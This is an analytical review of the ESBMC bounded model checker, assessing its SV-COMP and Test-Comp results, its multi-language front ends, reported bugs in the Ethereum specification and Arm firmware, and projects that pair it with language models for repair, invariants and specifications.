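In ReachSafety, ESBMC-kind gave more correct answers than the winner, 9,729 against 8,418, but 2,456 of them earned no points because validators failed to confirm them. CPAchecker lost 365 answers in this way. ESBMC-kind had 599 unconfirmed answers in 2025. After that, the organisers stopped accepting proofs in an old witness format from active teams and cut the time for checking a proof from 15 minutes to five. These changes and the larger number of tasks may explain part of the increase.

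ESBMC-kind had the highest score of any tool, including unranked ones, on programs with floating-point numbers (1,009 points) and on programs that build data structures in memory (353). Neither subcategory requires witnesses for proofs. ESBMC's unconfirmed answers match the known results, so they should count in its favour when the only question is how often it is right, but they are a serious gap for anyone who needs a proof that a second tool can check.

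ESBMC-kind gave no wrong answers in ReachSafety, down from 14 the year before, while CPAchecker raised two false alarms and Symbiotic one. But ESBMC-kind's second place depends on the exclusion of the inactive tools VeriAbsL and VeriAbs, which scored 14,404 and 14,056, both more than the winner.

SoftwareSystems accounted for nearly three quarters of ESBMC-kind's overall gain since 2025, after adjusting for the different numbers of tasks. ESBMC-kind's score in that category rose from −1,948 to 14, which is still very poor given the maximum of 7,140.

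### Fourteen points for real software

SoftwareSystems contains code from programs that people use, such as Linux drivers and BusyBox, a bundle of Unix commands for small devices. The full results of SV-COMP (2026) show where the 14 points came from:

| Subcategory | Tasks | Points | Points per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux drivers, forbidden call | 2,318 | 1,608 | 0.69 |
| Amazon's C library, forbidden call | 349 | 180 | 0.52 |
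| Other software, forbidden call | 70 | 35 | 0.50 |
| Coreutils (standard Unix commands), overflow | 29 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Linux drivers, memory safety | 142 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Linux drivers, termination | 215 | 16 | 0.07 |
| Intel's TDX module, forbidden call | 836 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Large Linux drivers, forbidden call | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| uthash (a hash-table library), five subcategories | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Coreutils, memory safety | 163 | −56 | −0.34 |
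| Other software, memory safety | 49 | −31 | −0.63 |
| BusyBox, overflow | 65 | −64 | −0.98 |

The points add up to 1,708, but the values in the last column add up to only 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by the 16 subcategories and multiplying by the 4,394 tasks gives 14. The loss on 65 BusyBox tasks more than cancels the gain on 2,318 driver tasks.

Beyer and Strejček's report lists wrong proofs and false alarms only for medallists and refers readers to the competition's website for detailed tables and raw data. ESBMC-kind's score of −64 on BusyBox still leaves only three possibilities for its wrong answers. SV-COMP gives the running time of successful runs, and ESBMC-kind had no successful runs in that subcategory, so the score consists entirely of penalties. It must come from two wrong proofs at 32 points each, four false alarms at 16 points each, or one wrong proof and two false alarms.

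The penalties explain only part of ESBMC-kind's low score. If it had given no answer for any task in the three subcategories with negative scores, it would have had about 550 points, still far behind CPAchecker's 1,496 in third place. It also scored no points on uthash, which supplies five of the 16 subcategories. Symbiotic did worse than ESBMC-kind on the main group of driver tasks, with 1,328 points, but finished with 2,614 in the category, about 1,800 of them from the 150 uthash tasks.

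The formula therefore exaggerates the difference between the two tools, at least for someone who wants to check drivers. But the weakness is real and affected the overall ranking. About 1,100 points in SoftwareSystems would have been enough to lift ESBMC-kind to third place.

### The comparison with CBMC

CBMC, the tool from which ESBMC descends, scored 11,066 overall in 2026, less than half of ESBMC-kind's total. This is a weak comparison because CBMC was inactive, meaning that the organisers ran it without its team's support. Nobody therefore adapted it to new tasks or corrected errors that the trial runs exposed. The organisers did let inactive tools use the old witness format for proofs.

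Separate scores for proofs and bug reports show how much this could matter:

| Tool | Proofs | Bug reports | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESBMC-kind | 18,732 | 5,232 | 23,964 |
| CBMC (inactive) | 13,998 | −2,932 | 11,066 |

Bug reports account for 8,164 points of the 12,898-point gap between ESBMC-kind and CBMC. CBMC lost more points to false alarms than it gained from correct bug reports, and an active team would try to remove false alarms before the final run. In the Termination category, CBMC scored slightly more than ESBMC-kind, with 1,085 points to 1,074. The overall result doesn't show which tool is better when both teams prepare an entry.

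### The ten-second claim

Dantas and colleagues call ESBMC the fastest verifier in 2024 for ReachSafety tasks under a ten-second limit. They disclose that this result comes from an analysis of the data after the competition. SV-COMP has no ten-second category, and the official limit was 15 minutes.

Such an analysis can be useful, because a programmer who checks code after every change will care more about ten seconds than about 15 minutes. But developers who already know the results can compute a ranking for any time limit and category, then pick the combination that suits their tool. The claim would be more convincing if the team had fixed the limit in advance.

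Judging by the official figures for 2026, ESBMC-kind seems quick in this category. It used 57 hours of processor time on the tasks for which it earned points, or about 28 seconds per task. CPAchecker averaged 67 seconds and Symbiotic 97, though each tool solved a different set of tasks. In the overall ranking, Beyer and Strejček name Goblint as the best tool for running time.

### FuSeBMC and the testing competition

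ESBMC's developers also cite victories in Test-Comp, a related competition for tools that generate test inputs. In its Cover-Error category, the inputs must trigger an error, and in Cover-Branches they should execute as many of the program's branches as possible. ESBMC entered under its own name in 2020 and came third in bug finding, according to ESBMC's *Intl. Software Testing Competitions (Test-Comp)*.

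FuSeBMC won the later awards. It combines ESBMC with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzer covers easy branches quickly but rarely satisfies a condition such as `x == 48271` by chance, whereas ESBMC's solver can calculate the required value. FuSeBMC came second overall in 2021 and has won every year from 2022 to 2026. The organisers' results for Test-Comp (2024) confirm that it came first in Cover-Error, Cover-Branches and the overall ranking that year.

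ESBMC deserves part of the credit, but how much is unclear because the placings don't separate its contribution from the fuzzer's. FuSeBMC has used ESBMC 6.4, an old version, in every competition since 2021, so its recent wins are no evidence that newer versions of ESBMC are better. The award counts differ here too, with Dantas and colleagues reporting eight Test-Comp awards up to 2024 and the project listing twelve.

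### Known programs and new ones

SV-COMP is good evidence of how ESBMC compares with other maintained tools under equal conditions, but weaker evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar code. The tasks are public, and before the final run the organisers test each tool on them, show the teams the results and let them submit corrected versions. In 2026 they carried out 7.5 million of these trial runs, compared with 1.07 million runs in the final evaluation. This doesn't make the ranking unfair, since all teams have the same opportunity, but it means that ESBMC-kind's clean record in ReachSafety applies to programs its developers could study beforehand. ESBMC's entries also cover only C, so they don't test its support for Python, Solidity or other languages.

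The mix of programs also affects the scores. More than a quarter of the C tasks come from Juliet, a collection of short programs written to demonstrate common flaws. ESBMC-kind scored highest on Juliet's overflow tasks, with 8,412 of 9,310 possible points. It lost 64 points on the overflow tasks from BusyBox, which is real software. No tool did well on those tasks, and the best, Mopsa, scored 14 out of 100.

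## Other languages, real bugs and AI-related code

Papers that Cordeiro co-wrote provide most of the evidence about ESBMC's use on languages other than C, on industrial firmware and alongside language models.

### One checker, several languages

Each front end translates its language into a GOTO program, the common internal form. Loop unrolling, k-induction and the solver interfaces all work on GOTO programs, so developers who add a language only need to write the translation.

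The translation is still hard because a GOTO program consists of little more than assignments, jumps, assumptions and assertions, and the developers have to model everything else by hand. Python has classes, so the front end must find the method a call refers to by searching the object's class and then its base classes in order. CHERI C runs on processors that store bounds and permissions with every pointer. According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC represents each of these pointers as a record of address, base, length, permissions and a validity tag, and adds a check wherever the program uses it. In Solidity, the language of Ethereum's smart contracts, a contract that calls another may be called back before it has finished updating its own records. ESBMC models this as an extra call that may or may not happen at that point.

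ESBMC also uses hand-built models in place of real libraries. Its website lists models for the C standard library, much of the C++ one, Python's lists, dictionaries and strings, and the Kotlin and Java library. If a model behaves differently from the real library, ESBMC can miss an error or report a false one.

Judged by their published tests, only C++ comes close to C in maturity. The years below are from Dantas and colleagues:

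| Language | Year | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C++ | 2012, rebuilt on Clang in 2023 | Mature; reads versions up to C++20 |
| CUDA (programs for NVIDIA graphics chips) | 2014 | Experimental; relies on a model of the CUDA libraries |
| Solidity | 2022 | Experimental; found all known flaws in 50 contracts chosen because they had flaws |
| CHERI C | 2022 | Experimental; the ready-made program is a pre-release |
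| Kotlin | 2022 | Experimental; works through Jimple, an intermediate form of Java bytecode |
| Python | 2024 | Experimental but under active development; needs type annotations |
| Rust | 2024 | Unfinished |

ESBMC's website and readme are both inconsistent about Rust support. The website lists Rust as a supported language but later calls the Rust front end "ongoing work". The readme names Rust in its first sentence but omits it from the list of front ends. Dantas and colleagues describe a complete translation from the Rust compiler's intermediate code. Their total of nine languages counts C++ twice.

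### Python and the Ethereum specification

A Python variable has no fixed type, but a solver needs each variable's type, such as integer or fraction, to analyse a program. In *ESBMC-Python*, Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues (2024) used Python's optional type annotations, such as `n: int`, which Python ignores when the program runs. Their front end builds a syntax tree with Python's own parser and adds types where the programmer left them out. For example, it treats `n = nondet_int()` as `n: int = nondet_int()`. The team left type inference for more complex program flows to future work.

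This approach depends on correct annotations, as an example in ESBMC's readme shows. The program stores two results of `random()`, which returns a fraction between 0 and 1, in variables called cond and x, both annotated as integers. It divides by x if cond is zero and divides x by 10 otherwise. ESBMC reports a division by zero for a cond of about 0.00000000026 and an even smaller x. Neither number is zero, so Python would divide x by 10. ESBMC apparently truncated both fractions to 0 to match the annotations. The program can divide by zero, since `random()` can return exactly 0, but not with the values ESBMC reports.

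Farias and colleagues tested the front end on 85 small programs, and ESBMC gave the right answer on all of them in about 30 milliseconds each. They wrote these programs themselves to cover the features that the front end supports, so the result shows that the translation works as they intended but is little evidence of how well ESBMC handles ordinary Python code.

Their most important finding was in the Ethereum consensus specification, the rules by which the computers in the Ethereum network agree on the state of the blockchain. The rules include Python functions with full type annotations, which suits ESBMC well. After adding Ethereum's own number types, such as 64-bit unsigned integers, the team checked the functions one at a time with arbitrary arguments. ESBMC found a division by zero in `integer_squareroot`, which in essence did this:

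```python
x = n
y = (x + 1) // 2
while y < x:
    x = y
    y = (x + n // x) // 2
return x
```

If n is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest 64-bit value, x + 1 wraps round to 0, so y becomes 0. Since 0 is less than x, the loop begins and sets x to 0. The next line then divides n by 0.

Farias and colleagues write that the maintainers confirmed and fixed the problem. That makes it a real bug, but ESBMC let n take any value, and the paper doesn't establish that any other part of the specification could pass the value that triggered it. Dantas and colleagues link the finding to more than $115 billion in staked cryptocurrency and write of "defects", although the original paper reports only one.

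### Arm's Realm Management Monitor

The Realm Management Monitor is firmware that isolates protected areas called realms from each other on Arm processors. Arm specifies each of the monitor's commands by the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Arm's engineers generate test harnesses from this specification and had already found and fixed several errors by running CBMC on them. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024), Wu, Xiong and colleagues ran ESBMC 7.4 and CBMC 5.94 on the harnesses for eight commands, with 16 GB of memory and a 5,000-second limit.

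The tools agreed on five commands. On the other three, ESBMC reported more failed assertions:

| Command | ESBMC | CBMC | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMI_REALM_ACTIVATE | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| RMI_REALM_DESTROY | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| RMI_DATA_DESTROY | at least 26 | 22 | at least 4 |

These differences add up to the 23 violations the paper reports as new. Wu and colleagues had confirmed only one cause, a conversion of a pointer to an integer in RMI_REALM_DESTROY. They were still investigating the rest, partly because ESBMC's counterexamples contained hundreds or thousands of states. They note that the conversion can affect conditions throughout that command, so one fault may explain many of the 16 extra failures. Arm's developers had written a fix for it before the experiment, but the fix was still waiting for review.

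The team reduced the problem to a few lines of C that take the address of an array element and check whether it is among the 4,095 highest possible addresses. If so, the code negates the address and asserts that the result is below 6. An address of −2,048 passes the check but fails the assertion. ESBMC's analysis covered such addresses and CBMC's did not, and a CBMC developer confirmed a bug in CBMC's memory model.

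ESBMC's website overstates the result as "23 new vulnerabilities that other tools missed". The violations are assertions that can fail in a test harness, and the study doesn't show that an attacker could exploit any of them.

ESBMC was also much slower at listing every failure. It took minutes for most commands, while CBMC took seconds. It ran out of time on RMI_DATA_DESTROY, so the table shows "at least 26" for that command. For RMI_REALM_DESTROY, it called the solver 114 times, once for each property, compared with two calls for CBMC.

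### What case reports leave out

Reports like these show that ESBMC can find errors in important code, but not how often it does. Farias and colleagues don't say how many functions of the Ethereum specification they tried, how many the front end couldn't process or how many false alarms they had to examine. Researchers also have little reason to write a paper about firmware in which they found no errors.

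Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, give more of these figures for BMC-Agent, a system in which language models prepare code for a bounded model checker. They applied it, with CBMC as the checker, to 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI. The run produced 3,670 raw counterexamples, which the system merged into 785 groups. It passed 161 combinations of function and property to a final plausibility check and reported 43 possible bugs. The researchers confirmed 21 of these by reading the source code. The other 22 were wrong or unproven, even after the filtering.

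### Neural networks and code written by AI

A trained neural network, written in C, is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, so ESBMC can check it like any other program. The user lets the inputs vary within a small range and asserts something about the output, for example that an image classifier doesn't change its answer. Suppose a network has a single neuron, which computes max(0, 2x − 1), and the assertion is that the result stays below 0.1 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The solver can return the counterexample x = 0.6, which gives 0.2. Real networks are much harder to check because every such neuron has two cases, zero or positive, and 100 of them can combine in up to 2^100 ways.

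SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* for 2025 list a set of neural-network programs in the floating-point group. The group also contains many other numerical programs, so ESBMC-kind's top score there in 2026 doesn't measure how well the tool handles neural-network programs.

ESBMC also labels flaws in code that language models write. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of generated C programs that ESBMC checked. A counterexample is stronger evidence of a flaw than the opinion of a person or another language model. But a program without a counterexample may still contain errors beyond the bound, and any mistake in ESBMC's library models can make the labels wrong.

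According to Dantas and colleagues, the collection has 112,000 programs from seven language models, and most contain at least one violation. They date the work to October 2024, over a year after the first FormAI paper, so they may have combined figures from two versions. Either way, the models are now at least two years old, so the finding shouldn't be used to estimate the error rate of current ones.

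### ESBMC as a judge of a model's proposals

In much of the group's recent work, a language model makes a suggestion and ESBMC accepts or rejects it. The earliest example is ESBMC-AI, a repair system that Yiannis Charalambous, Norbert Tihanyi, Cordeiro and others began in 2023. When ESBMC finds an error, the system gives the language model the source code, the violated property and the counterexample. The model rewrites the code, ESBMC checks the new version, and the process repeats if the check fails.

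Dantas and colleagues report that this repaired up to 80% of buffer overflows and invalid pointer accesses. They describe the sample as 50,000 C programs in one place and as programs with deliberately introduced defects in another, so they seem to be describing two different experiments. They also give a rate of about 41% for deadlocks and data races, although they write in a chart caption that the original paper has no figures for other types of error. The 80% is best read as an early result with models such as GPT-4, since today's models are much better programmers.

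Passing the check doesn't make a repair correct. Take a loop that adds up the elements of an array but reads one element too many:

```c
for (i = 0; i <= n; i++)
    sum += a[i];
```

The right repair changes `<=` to `<`. Deleting the loop also removes the invalid access, and ESBMC would accept that version unless someone had written an assertion about the sum. Even the properties ESBMC checks may hold only up to the bound.

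Loop invariants are a better fit, because ESBMC can test everything that matters about them. In a method that Muhammad Pirzada, Giles Reger, Ahmed Bhayat and Cordeiro presented in 2024, a language model reads a loop and suggests invariants, and ESBMC checks each one before using it in a proof. In the earlier example of a loop that increases x until it reaches 10, a model might suggest that x is always at most 9. ESBMC would reject this because it starts out true but becomes false when the loop raises x from 9 to 10. It would accept the suggestion that x is at most 10. The check is essential because a false invariant would exclude runs that can happen, and any bugs in them.

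*ConVer* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to larger programs by adding function contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees. ESBMC can then check a function once and use its contract wherever the program calls it. One loop in the paper adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1, with the invariant sum = i(i − 1)/2. At the start, i and sum are both 0. Each pass adds i, which gives i(i + 1)/2, the same formula for the next value of i. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the sum is n(n − 1)/2, and the proof needs no unrolling, however large n is.

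SpecVerify, from 2025, gives the language model a larger role. Weiqi Wang, Marie Farrell, Cordeiro and Liping Zhao used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate written requirements into conditions that ESBMC can check. Dantas and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.5% on nine systems from Lockheed Martin, similar to that of NASA's CoCoSim tool but with fewer false alarms. ESBMC can't catch a mistake in the translation. If a requirement says that a valve must close within two seconds and the model writes three, ESBMC may prove that the valve closes within three seconds, which doesn't show that it meets the requirement. Dantas and colleagues call SpecVerify a "defence industrial deployment" in their conclusion, but elsewhere in the survey they more accurately call it an initial feasibility demonstration.

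Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Nina Narodytska, who are outside the group, have also had success combining a language model with a verifier. In their system, Lemur, the model proposes intermediate claims and the verifier checks them. Dantas and colleagues report that Lemur solved 107 tasks, while ESBMC alone solved 68. On 47 especially hard tasks, Lemur solved 25 and ESBMC solved one. These results support the idea behind Cordeiro's AI work, but they also show how much the lack of a source of good invariants limited ESBMC.

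### BMC-Agent and the NVIDIA claim

BMC-Agent, which Cordeiro co-authored, is a more recent test of the same idea. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and checks each function separately. For example, if a function reads four bytes from an address p, the language model first proposes the condition that p isn't null. The checker then finds a case in which p points to fewer than four bytes, and the model tightens the condition to require four readable bytes. Before accepting the new condition, the system uses the solver to check whether the function's known callers always meet it, because a condition that is too strict could hide a real bug.

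BMC-Agent normally uses CBMC but can also run ESBMC 8.3.0. Sun and colleagues compared both on 27 tasks from Amazon's C library and on 29 Linux drivers that all contain a reachable error:

| Tool | Amazon: proofs (of 20) | Amazon: bugs (of 7) | Amazon: false alarms | Linux: bugs (of 29) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESBMC alone | 13 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| BMC-Agent with ESBMC | 13 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| CBMC alone | 18 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
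| BMC-Agent with CBMC | 18 | 7 | 0 | 18 |

The language models helped both checkers on the drivers. Some of ESBMC's gain may instead come from a change of method, since it used k-induction when run alone and ordinary bounded checking inside BMC-Agent. When run alone, ESBMC also reported one faulty driver as safe. CBMC did at least as well as ESBMC in every comparison, even though ESBMC scored much higher overall in SV-COMP, but 56 tasks are a small sample.

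The team also sent 42 fixes to Linux developers, who had accepted 14 of them by 23 November 2026. These are the best-confirmed bugs in any of this work because the kernel's maintainers reviewed the patches independently. But Sun and colleagues don't credit any of them to ESBMC, and CBMC was the default checker.

In May 2026, before Cordeiro's name appeared on that paper, Dantas and colleagues claimed that his group had made the first industrial deployment of "agentic" model checking, in which language models direct the checker, on NVIDIA's OpenSMA code. Their evidence is a commit titled "Add ESBMC verification harnesses for OpenSMA", made in late April 2026, three to four weeks before *Agentic Model Checking* came out.

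The commit is weak support for the claim because it is in a repository under Cordeiro's own account and its title mentions neither agents nor language models. It can show that Cordeiro added harnesses for NVIDIA's code on a certain date, but a deployment would mean that NVIDIA used the system in its own work. Dantas and colleagues cite no statement from the company. They add that their system keeps what the solver has learned from one suggestion to the next, which should save time, but they give no measurements. They also describe BMC-Agent as a rival that works only with CBMC and Kani, a checker for Rust, but the current version of BMC-Agent also supports ESBMC.
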